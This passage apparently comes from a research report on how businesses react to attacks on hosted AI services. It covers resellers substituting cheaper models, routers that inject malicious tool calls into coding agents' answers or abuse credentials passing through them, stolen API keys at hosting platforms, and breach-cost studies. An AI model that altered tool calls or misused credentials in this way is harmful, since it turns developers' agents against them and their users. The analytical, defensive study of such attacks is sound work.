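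However, a router's reaction is a poor guide to what an ordinary business would do, because a router can switch suppliers more easily. If several hosts run the same model, OpenRouter can drop one and send the requests to another without its customers changing their software. OpenRouter and Atlas Cloud also had reputations to protect, and acting against a supplier helped them show that they were not at fault.

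Usage figures from the period don't show how the leaks affected customers' trust. The three most widely used models on OpenRouter in October, measured by the amount of text processed, were Chinese, but Dragos didn't publish its findings until 19 November. The October figures therefore show only how much customers used these models before hearing about the leaks.

### Resellers that sold one model as another

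A customer also trusts an intermediary to supply the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "shadow APIs" do so. These unofficial services use their own credentials to resell commercial models, including in countries where the developers don't offer them. The paper's definition excludes OpenRouter and other routers that disclose where they send requests.

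The researchers started with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 called a shadow API. The researchers then searched for other code that used the same web addresses, and found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

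They then audited three of the more popular services, with eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in total. The main test used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and another three (12.5%) passed but gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), a blog post about the audit, says one endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

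Fingerprints are probabilistic, so Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof. False alarms alone probably don't explain so many failures. If the test wrongly failed one genuine endpoint in ten, it would fail two or three out of 24 on average, and would fail 11 or more in fewer than one in 100,000 audits. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a poor reference fingerprint for one model could make that model fail on all three services.

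On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. A drop this large would matter to a customer building a medical product, whatever its cause. The similar scores don't prove that each service swapped the model, because they could also come from a shared supplier or a shared technical fault.

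The 45.83% refers to endpoints at three services, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, and they decline to extend it to the other 14. The blog post wrongly says that they audited all 17 services and that nearly half of the providers weren't running the model they charged for.

The audit also found that scores for harmful answers through the shadow APIs ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's score to nearly twice that score. This matters for the attack experiments described earlier, because a researcher who uses such a service to count the queries needed to make a named model misbehave may be measuring a different model.

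Conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the 187 papers, so neither researchers' use of these services nor reviewers' approval of the papers was a sign that the services were reliable. Some researchers may have doubted the services but used them because official access was unavailable in their country or too expensive.

### Routers that altered answers

Altered answers are more dangerous when software acts on them. An AI agent runs tool calls, which are commands in the model's answers. As Xie and colleagues explain, a coding agent can run these commands with the developer's authority. A router could change the name of a software package in a command and make the agent install a malicious package. The model's safety training offers no protection, because the router changes the answer after the model writes it.

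*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, tested 428 routers for such behaviour. The blog post says they bought access to 28 through online marketplaces such as Taobao and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, nine routers (2.1%) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (4.2%) abused credentials that passed through them. The blog post says 17 of the 18 touched planted AWS keys and one took the private key to an Ethereum wallet.

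One of the nine routers that inserted commands was a paid service, so paying didn't guarantee honesty. That router made up 3.6% of the paid routers, and the other eight made up 2% of the free ones, but a single case is too few to show that paid routers are worse. The sample consisted of cheap and free services, so these rates don't apply to large routers or to gateways that companies run themselves.

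The true rates among the tested routers may be higher. Two adjusted their behaviour to avoid detection. Even without doing this, a router that altered one answer in 1,000 would pass a test of 100 requests about 90% of the time. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* distinguishes four levels of alteration, from the crudest, which replaces the whole answer, to the subtlest, which adds text that a language model has polished to resemble the genuine answers. A test that looks for obvious changes could miss the subtler ones.

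A developer who reads each command before it runs might notice a wrong package name. But when the researchers ran a decoy, 401 of the 440 agent sessions they recorded were set to run commands without human approval.

A company can avoid these router operators by running its own gateway, but it then has to trust the people who maintain the gateway software. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, one such gateway, that collected credentials from the machines where users installed them. According to a blog post about the attack, the attackers had first compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, then stolen the token for publishing new versions. The post estimates that the malicious versions reached more than 1,000 corporate environments within a few hours.

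## Surveys and statistical studies of customers after a breach

Customers can react only to an attack they know about, and they may care little about one that harms somebody else. The attacks described so far differ in whether customers are likely to learn of them and in whom they harm.

| Attack | Who is harmed | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Induced error | The customer that acts on the wrong answer, and its own users | A wrong answer that looks like an ordinary mistake |
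| Copied model | The model's owner | Usually nothing; perhaps a cheaper rival later, or new restrictions on the API |
| Leaked data | The customer, and the people its data describes | Nothing until somebody discloses the leak or misuses the data |
| Stolen key | The account owner, or the provider if it waives the bill | An unexpected bill, an exhausted quota or a suspended key |

Errors caused by an attacker affect a customer's confidence in the model's answers more than its confidence in the provider's security. Suppose an insurer screens claims with a hosted model and a fraudster gets a forged invoice past it. The insurer may never learn that the fraudster searched for the weakness, and in that case it will treat the error as an ordinary mistake. If it does find out, it may stop using the model to screen claims but still use it to summarise letters.

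Copying a model doesn't change customers' data or the answers they get, and competition from the copy may even lower the price. Customers are more likely to notice the provider's response, such as hiding log probabilities or checking new accounts more strictly. Some might also conclude that if a provider can't protect its own model, it can't protect their prompts, although the two need different defences.

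A customer has the clearest reason to leave when its data leaks, because it sent the data on the understanding that the provider would keep it private. If its API key is stolen, the customer may blame itself, since keys often leak from customers' own systems. Its trust in the provider may then depend on whether it gets a refund.

### What breached companies told researchers

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report (2026) includes figures on incidents involving AI models. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, interviewing staff at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results. It sells security software and consulting, so it benefits when companies worry about breaches. The sample leaves out organisations without a breach, so it can't show how common breaches are among all businesses.

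More than 20% of these organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. In the previous year's report (IBM, 2025), 13% did, and another 8% were unsure whether they had had one. Attackers may have become more active, but companies also use more AI than a year earlier and may have got better at noticing attacks on it.

The most common causes in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). If 27% applies to a little over 120 organisations, each cause accounts for about 33 of them. The first category doesn't separate serving APIs from other software, and a compromised API may mean only a stolen key.

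Model inversion incidents, in which an attacker extracts sensitive training data from a model, were the most expensive, averaging $6.07 million according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). Of IBM's categories, model inversion is the closest to a black-box attack, although an attacker with the model's weights could also do it. The average must come from only some of the roughly 120 organisations, so a few very expensive cases could have raised it.

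Joos (2026) reports in The Decoder that, in the same study, incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average and those without it cost $4.70 million. The first group must include much more than attacks on models, so the difference doesn't isolate the extra cost of such an attack. If every breach belongs to one group or the other, an overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of breaches involved AI, more than twice the share that targeted AI models or applications. The group probably includes cases in which criminals used AI to attack something else, or in which employees used AI tools without permission.

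These costs include lost business, the part most closely connected with trust. Help Net Security reports that lost business, together with the work of detecting and escalating breaches, caused most of the year's rise in cost. But the total doesn't separate business lost because systems were down from business lost because customers left. The total also comes from the breached companies, whose staff may not know why a customer didn't renew.

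Customers may keep buying from a provider for months after a breach because they haven't heard about it. Organisations in the study took 247 days on average to identify and contain a breach. Breaches that came through a business partner were among the slowest to resolve, and this kind of compromise added more to the cost of a breach than any other single factor.

The study also shows that stated plans can easily mislead. In May 2026, Ponemon went back to the 602 organisations, and 456 replied. Of these, 356 had heard about AI models with advanced hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. IBM contrasts the 85% that planned to spend more on security after learning about such models with the 64% that had planned to do so after their own breach. According to Help Net Security, the 85% is a share of the 356 organisations that knew about the models, or about 303. That is 66% of all those that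 replied, so if none of the others planned an increase, the difference from 64% almost disappears. Neither percentage measures how many organisations spent more.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, cite a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC in which more than half of chief executives expected breaches to threaten trust in their industries within five years. Ransomware gangs seem to expect similar damage, since IBM found that they most often put pressure on victims by threatening their brand's reputation (41%). Both results concern what people expect customers to do, and neither shows whether businesses that buy AI services changed provider after a breach.

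### Shoppers' intentions and purchases

A survey and a sales study from the autumn of 2014 give a rough idea of how far customers' intentions and behaviour can differ. CreditCards.com published the survey that October. *Many Americans Say They Will Avoid Breached Retailers, Study Shows* (Lemos, 2014) reports that 45% of the 865 Americans surveyed would "definitely" or "probably" avoid a retailer during the coming holiday season if they learned that attackers had breached it.

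Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for a fall in sales at Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, after it acknowledged a breach in which criminals stole 56 million payment card numbers. They had debit card transactions from 302 stores over 20 weeks, about half of them before the news.

The breach affected every store, so there were no unaffected stores to use for comparison. Hydari and colleagues instead used the distance to the nearest branch of Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor. Angry customers could easily switch at the 188 stores with a Lowe's within three miles, but would find it harder at the other 114. The researchers then calculated a difference in differences:

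effect = (change at stores near a Lowe's) − (change at the other stores)

If sales had fallen by 6% in the first group and 5% in the second, the estimated effect would have been a fall of about one percentage point. Subtracting the second change removes seasonal effects that are the same in both groups.

The estimated effect on sales was close to zero but imprecise. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The data on visits give stronger evidence. Visits rose by about 1% at stores near a competitor relative to other stores, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 5%.

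If anywhere near 45% of customers had avoided the stores with a competitor nearby, the decline in visits would have been obvious. But the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The sales data end on 16 November, before most of the holiday season, and the survey asked about an unnamed retailer. The subtraction would also have removed any cutback that was equal across all Home Depot stores.

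Hydari and colleagues suggest that news of a breach barely changes customers' estimates of the chance of another. Someone who expects every large retailer to lose data sooner or later gains little by switching to a competitor. A business might reason the same way about AI providers, especially after reading about leaks at several of them.

### How long customers stay away

Individual customers' records can show changes that don't appear in a company's total sales. In *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) studied a retailer that sold through several channels. They compared customers whose information had leaked with customers whose information hadn't, before and after the announcement.

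In *When the Data Are Out*, Dana Turjeman and Fred Feinberg studied a breach at a website for people seeking extramarital affairs. Hackers had taken every user's details, so there were no unaffected users to serve as a comparison group. The researchers instead compared users with others who had joined earlier and reached the same stage of membership before the breach. For instance, if the breach came in one man's sixth week, he could be compared with men who had completed their sixth week before it happened. This adjusts for changes in how people use such a site after they join. The study covered 43,000 paying male users in the United States, according to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019).

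*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* examines breaches in India, including one at a food delivery platform. In *Customer responses and economic consequences of data breach announcements*, Molitor describes a study of a breach that exposed more than 380 million customer records in the hospitality industry. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* quotes a healthcare study whose researchers used a year of location records from a quarter of Seattle's population to see how people's visits changed after a medical data breach.

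| Setting | Reaction | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer with several channels (Janakiraman and colleagues) | Exposed customers spent less and moved to channels the breach hadn't affected | Faded over time |
| Site for extramarital affairs (*When the Data Are Out*) | Less searching and messaging, more deletion of photos | Signs of a return to normal by the third week |
| Food delivery in India (*Transient Customer Response*) | Digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash | Gone three months later |
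| Hospitality (Molitor) | Revenue fell | About two months |
| Healthcare in Seattle (Public Citizen) | 77% of consumers reduced their visits, by 18% | Still present after ten months |

Most of these reactions lasted weeks or a few months. The breach of the affair site was widely reported and exposed highly embarrassing data, but Michigan News describes the average fall in activity there as surprisingly modest. Married users reacted more strongly. Users who kept their photos private reacted less, perhaps because they wrongly thought the hackers couldn't have got their pictures.

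In several cases, customers changed how they dealt with the company without leaving. The retailer's customers moved to a different channel, and users of the affair site deleted photos. In India, the shift from digital payments towards cash suggests that some people kept ordering food but stopped trusting the platform with their payment details. A business could likewise keep using a model provider but stop sending it customer records, and the provider's revenue might hardly change.

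The healthcare study shows that reactions don't always fade quickly. Visits fell by about 14% on average, assuming no change among the 23% of consumers who didn't reduce theirs. The breach led 9% of consumers to switch to another brand and 20% to spread their visits more widely, while another 9% stopped using that kind of service. The effects were strongest among disadvantaged people, including those with limited access to alternatives, so the people who reacted most weren't just those who could leave most easily.

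Comparing exposed and unexposed customers of one company, as Janakiraman and colleagues did, can also underestimate the loss of trust. If news of the breach made all customers spend 5% less and those whose data leaked spend another 3% less, the comparison would measure only the 3% drop.

Customers' attitudes may take longer to recover than their behaviour. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, a study of people affected by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, calls this an open question. Earlier researchers usually surveyed victims only a few days after a breach.

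### Businesses that relied on an attacked supplier

A company choosing a model provider may be more like a manufacturer choosing a shipping firm than like a shopper. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020; published in a journal in 2023) studied what business customers did after a cyberattack disabled their suppliers.

The NotPetya attack began on 27 June 2017, when Russian military intelligence released malicious software through a Ukrainian tax program. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and disrupted some of them for weeks. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies hit directly, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. They then compared 233 customers of these companies with similar firms over the period 2014 to 2018.

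For example, researchers might compare a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk to one of similar size that used another shipper. The attack hit Maersk because of its Ukrainian subsidiary, which had nothing to do with the equipment makers, so differences between the two makers' results afterward are likely due to the attack.

The customers' operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their assets, about a quarter of the median ratio. A company with $1 billion in assets that normally earned $50 million would have earned about $37 million. In total, the customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the directly hit companies reported. The drop was 2.9 percentage points for customers with one to four suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss.

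Affected customers first added new suppliers and later dropped old ones. Within six months, they formed 13% to 15% more new relationships in the affected supplier's industry than comparable firms did. The increase came mainly from customers with few suppliers. In 2018, affected customers ended roughly 15% to 20% more relationships in that industry. When Crosignani and colleagues excluded the companies that NotPetya had hit, the 2018 difference shrank to between 2% and 7% and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that customers were dropping the affected suppliers in particular.

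A study that stopped after six months would have shown that customers added suppliers, but not that they later left. Businesses that depend on a hosted model might also add a second provider first, because they need a working replacement before they can cancel. A second contract could then be an early sign of declining trust, although companies also buy from two providers to save money or to get models with different strengths.

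Crosignani and colleagues attribute the departures to damage to the suppliers' reputation for reliability. The abstract of the published version, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), also reports persistent changes in supply relationships. But NotPetya stopped companies from delivering goods, which most data breaches don't do. A customer whose goods have been stuck in a port for three weeks has a reason to change suppliers even if it has no opinion on the supplier's security. The study is therefore more informative about attacks that interrupt a model service, such as theft that uses up a customer's quota, than about a leak of prompts from a service that keeps running.

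### Effects on share prices

Economists call the part of a share's return that market movements don't explain the abnormal return. The expected return, in brackets below, comes from the share's past relationship with the market:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The constant a is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and b measures how strongly the share responds to the market. Economists estimate both using data from before the news. The example below uses a hypothetical company with a = 0 and b = 1.2, so its shares usually fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%.

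| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.5% | −1.3% |
| After the announcement | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.7% | −0.1% |

The three abnormal returns add up to −1.6%. If the company was worth $50 billion, investors valued it at about $800 million less because of the news. The sum includes the day before the announcement because word of a breach can get out early.

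Kamiya and colleagues used the same three-day window for cyberattacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2017, including only attacks by outsiders that exposed personal information. The average abnormal return was −0.84%. Multiplying this by the companies' average value of $58.93 billion gives a loss of $495 million per attack. This calculation treats large and small companies as losing the same percentage. If small companies lost a larger percentage, the average loss in dollars would be lower.

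When attackers took financial information, such as bank details or social security numbers, the average abnormal return was −1.09%. When they took only other personal information, such as medical records or email addresses, the average wasn't significantly different from zero. Leaked prompts could fall into either group, or into neither if they contained source code or business plans.

Kamiya and colleagues also found that companies' sales grew more slowly for three years after attacks on financial information. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version of the study covering 188 attacks, reports that annual sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points, and by 5.4 points for retailers.

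This finding may be compatible with the Home Depot study's, since the two measure different things. A company whose growth slows from 8% to 4.8% still sells more each year. It may have kept its existing customers while attracting fewer new ones, or it may have expanded less, since Kamiya and colleagues found weak evidence that attacked companies cut investment. The Home Depot study covered only about ten weeks after the news, too short a period to show a difference in yearly growth. Comparing many companies over several years makes it harder to rule out other causes.

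Later researchers have found similar or smaller effects on share prices. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) used newswire headlines to find cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022, and measured abnormal returns in line with those in earlier studies. In a large international sample, Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues found an average fall of 0.25% on the day after an incident, which reversed in about two weeks. Investors may have overreacted at first, or may have learned later that the damage was smaller than they feared.

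The samples of Kamiya and Celeny end before most businesses began to use hosted language models. Applying the method to AI incidents would be difficult, because share prices move for many unrelated reasons. If a company's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day, it varies by about 2.6% over three days, three times the average effect Kamiya and colleagues found. A single company's share price after one incident is therefore very weak evidence of that incident's effect, though averaging over 100 incidents would reduce the noise to 0.26%.

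The effect on a large cloud company's share price would also be diluted. If model serving made up 5% of such a company's value and an incident destroyed a tenth of that 5%, the shares should fall by only 0.5%. The effect could be much larger for a smaller listed company that mainly serves models.

### How far the results apply to model serving

None of these studies isolates the effect of a black-box attack on a serving API, or shows people a successful attack on a model and measures their trust afterwards. IBM's figures on model inversion come closest, but they measure what the incidents cost the attacked organisations and include no comparison group of customers.

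The results on data breaches apply best to leaked prompts, because in both cases a customer entrusted data to a company that failed to protect it. Judging by these results, customers are unlikely to leave permanently in large numbers, but a model provider's customers may have more to lose than shoppers. Hydari and colleagues explain that American law generally makes the card issuer prove that a cardholder authorised a disputed payment. Most of Home Depot's customers could therefore expect their banks to cover any fraud. A company whose source code or negotiating position leaks has no comparable protection, and it can't replace the secret as a bank replaces a card.

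Customers that use a router may be able to change providers as easily as a Home Depot customer could drive to Lowe's. For customers that would have to rebuild their software first, the NotPetya results suggest that researchers should look at their choices at least a year after a leak.

Breach studies are much less useful for predicting how customers react to induced errors and copied models, since neither has to expose a customer's data. After a forged invoice gets through, the insurer has to decide whether the model is accurate enough, which may depend on how often it fails and whether a competitor's model does better. A shopper's reaction to a stolen card number is poor evidence of how the insurer will decide.

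An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give purchasing managers the same description of a provider, randomly vary one paragraph, and ask which kinds of data they would send to it. The paragraph would describe leaked prompts, a copied model, an induced error, stolen keys or no attack. If 60% of the managers who read about no attack would send customer records, the researchers would need about 390 managers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. The five versions would require almost 2,000 managers, who are harder to recruit than ordinary survey respondents. The managers would still be reporting only their intentions, as the shoppers did in 2014.

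A study of customers' behaviour could follow the design of Janakiraman and colleagues. If a leak exposed the prompts of some customers but not others, a researcher could compare how much each group used the service, and for what kinds of work, before and after the provider notified them. The researcher would need the provider's usage records, and a provider that was losing customers would have a commercial reason not to release them.

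## What customers of breached AI services did

Few providers publish usage records, so the evidence on how customers react to a breach comes mostly from incident notices, news reports and customers' own posts. In most of the cases below, attackers broke into a company that stored customers' keys for AI models, not into a model provider. These customers had reason to reconsider both the company that lost their keys and the provider that charged for the keys' use.

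### OpenCode Console

OpenCode is an open-source program that helps developers write software with AI models. The company behind it also sells OpenCode Console, an online service that stores a team's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so members can use the models without seeing the keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenCode confirmed on 17 October 2026 that an intruder had broken in the night before through an old system it was shutting down. The intruder may have taken keys saved by 1.4% of Console users.

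OpenCode emailed the affected users the same morning, but some had already lost money. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that several developers learned of the theft from their bills. One found charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, another put his losses at $1,700, and a third reported more than $700 in OpenAI charges before disconnecting the key. People with large bills are more likely to post them, so the typical loss was probably smaller. Wiz also collected such reports, which Infobae describes as isolated and not independently verified.

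The 1.4% is hard to convert into a number of people. OpenCode's chief executive claimed in July that it had about 13 million monthly users, and 1.4% of that would be 182,000. But the 13 million includes people who run only the open-source program and store no keys with the company, so the number of affected Console users could be far smaller.

Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned the credits the thieves had used, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. OpenCode said it was still reimbursing users for other unauthorised charges.

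Blocking a key stops the charges but also stops every application that uses the key. Safeguard, a software security firm, advised OpenCode's users to create replacement keys, install them everywhere, and then confirm that the old ones no longer worked. A customer can't follow that order if its provider blocks the key without warning, so the block may interrupt the customer's business.

OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack" but didn't explain how the attack worked. *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, mentions sceptics who call it an ordinary breach and say nobody has proved the thieves used the keys for distillation.

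The purpose of the theft doesn't change a customer's bill, but it may affect whom the customer blames. Customers may be more forgiving of a company caught up in a campaign against the large AI developers than of one that carelessly left their keys in a system it was retiring. OpenCode therefore had a reason to prefer the first explanation, whether or not it is true.

The reports describe developers posting warnings and OpenCode telling them to replace their keys, but give no figure for how many cancelled Console. Developers who lost confidence in Console could stop paying for it and keep using the open-source OpenCode program with keys stored locally, which Dax Raad, one of the founders, said never reach the company. The company would lose revenue, but its count of monthly users might not change. A team that kept Console could follow Safeguard's advice to give it a separate key with a spending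 limit, which would also be a sign of reduced trust.

### Platforms that told customers to replace their secrets

Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between early October and 5 November. In many of these cases, attackers targeted environment variables, the settings where an application keeps its passwords and keys. Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group.

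Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, reported one of the narrower exposures. On 6 October, it detected that an outsider had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. It found no evidence that the intruder had accessed models, training data or queries.

Fireworks also warned that deleting a key from its platform doesn't cancel the key. The customer has to revoke it with the company that issued it. A customer that closes its account after a breach therefore remains exposed until it revokes its keys.

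The harm may have spread beyond Fireworks' own customers. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI company Cognition, said on a podcast that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers get into Cursor, a coding tool, and distribute a malicious extension through its store. He called this account preliminary, and official statements from Fireworks and Cursor don't confirm the connection. Cursor said the extension could have affected at most 5,000 users. If Stamos is right, the number of accounts exposed at Fireworks understates the damage, because a stolen key can also put another company's users at risk.

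After an alert from Wiz on 30 October, the hosting platform Northflank gave much broader advice, telling customers to treat all their environment variables as compromised. Some customers reported that strangers had used their AI keys. Menow's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation* adds that on 31 October Northflank gave all customers, including those on free accounts, access to audit logs so they could look for suspicious activity themselves. Northflank's investigation was still open on 4 November.

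Railway also told every user to replace their keys, although its early analysis suggested that the attackers might have reached only some customers' data. UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports that Railway suspended deployments during the investigation, which effectively froze customers' websites and applications. By contrast, Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure, kept its customer-facing services working during its breach. According to The Block, an attacker entered on 26 October and reached production systems on 29 October. Chainstack detected the intrusion two days later and told customers to replace their credentials, which they could do without downtime.

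Broad warnings create work for customers who lost nothing. A company that runs 20 applications with ten secrets each has to replace 200 secrets, update the applications and check that they still work. But a narrow warning that is wrong is worse, because customers who trust it leave stolen secrets in use.

### Zeabur's two breaches

Zeabur, a small hosting platform with offices in Taiwan and Silicon Valley, gave such a warning in August 2026. An attacker had entered through a flaw in an application that a customer was running on the platform, then reached the database that held customers' environment variables. Lin (2026), in *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*, gives the times:

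| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 02:34 | First unusual requests |
| 27 August, 11:52 | Attacker begins reading environment variables in bulk |
| 28 August, 02:34 | Zeabur receives the first report of key abuse |
| 28 August, 08:53 | First notice to customers, which understates the scope |
| 28 August, 17:03 | Second notice |

Zeabur's monitoring hadn't detected the attack. The first report of abuse came less than 15 hours after the bulk reading began, much sooner than the four to seven days that thieves waited before heavily using the two keys in Wiz's study. Because the first notice was wrong, some customers lost another eight hours. At the speed and average price of the traffic on Wiz's first key, a thief could run up a bill of about $12,000 on a single key in that time.

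Zeabur promised to compensate customers for unauthorised charges on their AI accounts and planned to arrange payment for verified claims by 30 September. It asked them for screenshots from the model providers and, where possible, daily usage for each key. According to Zeabur's *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026), the company had verified about 63% of claims by 30 August and was still reviewing about 21%. Most of the remaining 16% presumably needed more evidence.

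These claims are among the few customer actions that a breached company has quantified, but Zeabur gave only percentages, so the total loss remains unknown. The claims are also weak evidence about trust, because a customer might file one and then leave, or stay only until the money arrives.

On 28 August Zeabur said it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed personal information, but Lin later reported that the attacker had read account information. On 30 August, changes to Zeabur's security settings accidentally disrupted the feature for managing environment variables, which customers needed to install their replacement keys. On 4 September Zeabur said that the affected systems were secure and that it had completed a "comprehensive rotation" of relevant internal credentials.

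Attackers broke into Zeabur again on 14 and 15 October. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that they accessed data from 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million environment-variable records. They used administrators' credentials that Zeabur had stored in readable form. Joseph Perry, a researcher at the security firm Arcova, says some credentials had been active since January 2024 and Zeabur apparently failed to replace them after the first breach. Zeabur thinks the attackers may have stolen the credentials in August, but nobody has confirmed this.

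On 19 October Zeabur announced that it would close. It will start shutting down some services on 1 December and turn off all servers by 31 December, which gives customers about ten weeks to move. It offered help with migration, continued to process compensation claims, and let customers request their unused balances in cash, according to Zeabur's list of updates.

Yuanlin Lin, the founder, said the platform was closing because it had become increasingly complex and hard to maintain, and because the breaches had exposed weaknesses in its security and operations. He didn't say that customers were leaving. A company with seven listed employees might have closed even if every customer had been willing to stay, so the closure is poor evidence of a collapse in trust.

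The figure of 321,810 accounts also probably overstates how many customers had to move. In *Our $2M Seed Round*, Lin (2025) reported over 5,000 individual paying customers in November 2025, growing by 10% to 15% a month. If that growth had continued, Zeabur would have had about 14,000 to 23,000 paying customers by October 2026, or 4% to 7% of its accounts. Most of the other accounts probably belonged to people who used free services or had stopped using the platform.

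A young company may have little room to compensate its customers. Zeabur raised $2 million in its funding round, and a single claim as large as the bill in Google's case, nearly $1 million, would equal almost half of that.

Every customer had to leave Zeabur once it announced its closure, so those departures don't show how many had lost trust in it. Cancellations in the weeks between the two breaches would be more informative, because customers then knew about the first breach and could still choose whether to stay. Zeabur's August reports include no cancellation figures.

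### Customers who wanted to stay

The hosting company Rackspace closed Rackspace Spot, a platform that auctioned spare computing capacity, after a breach. On 17 November an intruder used stolen credentials to enter the platform and could then read passwords and keys that affected customers had stored there. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports that Rackspace learned of the intrusion a day later from a customer. Within days it announced the shutdown and gave customers until 8 December to move.

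Some customers asked Rackspace to keep the service running. One wrote on Reddit that most users would gladly pay more to keep it, and called it by far the best option for people with the skills to use it. These customers knew about the breach, so for them the price and features apparently outweighed the risk. The posts can't show how common this view was, because customers who had lost confidence had less reason to ask for the service to continue. Some who wanted to stay may also have stored no valuable secrets on the platform.

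A business might accept a higher risk of a leak from a model that does a job much better or more cheaply than the alternatives.

### Suspending LiteLLM

Customers may also switch off the affected software. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, describes the March attack on LiteLLM, the gateway software discussed earlier, as part of a wider pattern of attacks on credentials that developers store. Because companies can download LiteLLM for free and run it themselves, a company that stops using it may have no contract to cancel, and its decision may not appear in any vendor's sales figures.

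Zeabur's AI Hub, which gave customers access to several models, used LiteLLM. On 28 August Zeabur saw suspicious activity involving LiteLLM and suspended AI Hub as a precaution. It later found that the attacker had created access keys for AI Hub but found no sign that anyone had used them. AI Hub was still suspended when Zeabur published its report in September. The attacker had created the keys with stolen Zeabur credentials, so the suspension doesn't show that Zeabur blamed LiteLLM or lost confidence in it.

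### When OpenAI dropped a supplier

The clearest case of a customer leaving was OpenAI, itself a model provider, which stopped using the analytics company Mixpanel. OpenAI had relied on Mixpanel to study activity on the website where developers manage their API accounts. In November 2025, attackers got into Mixpanel's systems by sending deceptive text messages and copied a file with details of OpenAI's users.

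The file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI said it contained no prompts, API keys, passwords or payment details. OpenAI's notice says the breach also involved a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website, although early reports said ChatGPT users weren't affected. The main risk was fraudulent email that used these details to look genuine.

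Reports disagree about when OpenAI learned of the breach. Shrivastava (2025), in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*, writes that Mixpanel told OpenAI on 9 November and sent it the stolen data on 25 November. Protos, in *OpenAI, CoinTracker user data leaked after third-party hacked via SMS*, dates the breach to 8 November and says OpenAI was told only on 25 November. CoinTracker, a cryptocurrency tax firm that also used Mixpanel, said it received details on 21 November.

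OpenAI's users were receiving its notices by 27 November, almost three weeks after the theft. By Protos's account, OpenAI told them within two days of hearing about the breach, but by Shrivastava's, it had known for more than two weeks that something was wrong and had only had the data for two days.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced wider security checks on its other suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Confirms Mixpanel Breach Exposed Names, Emails Of Some API Users* (2025). Dropping Mixpanel was easy because OpenAI's API doesn't need an analytics service to answer requests. OpenAI also had millions of its own users to reassure. The decision shows that a business customer will drop a supplier over a fairly mild leak when switching is easy, but not what a business would do if the supplier provided the model its product depends on.

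OpenAI's customers had chosen OpenAI and probably knew nothing about Mixpanel. Some criticised OpenAI for treating the breach as Mixpanel's rather than its own. Customers didn't need to change their keys or passwords, so staying with OpenAI took almost no effort. None of the reports describes a customer who left.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time from intrusion to first notice | Who covered unauthorised charges | How hard it was to leave | What customers did |
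|---|---|---|---|---|
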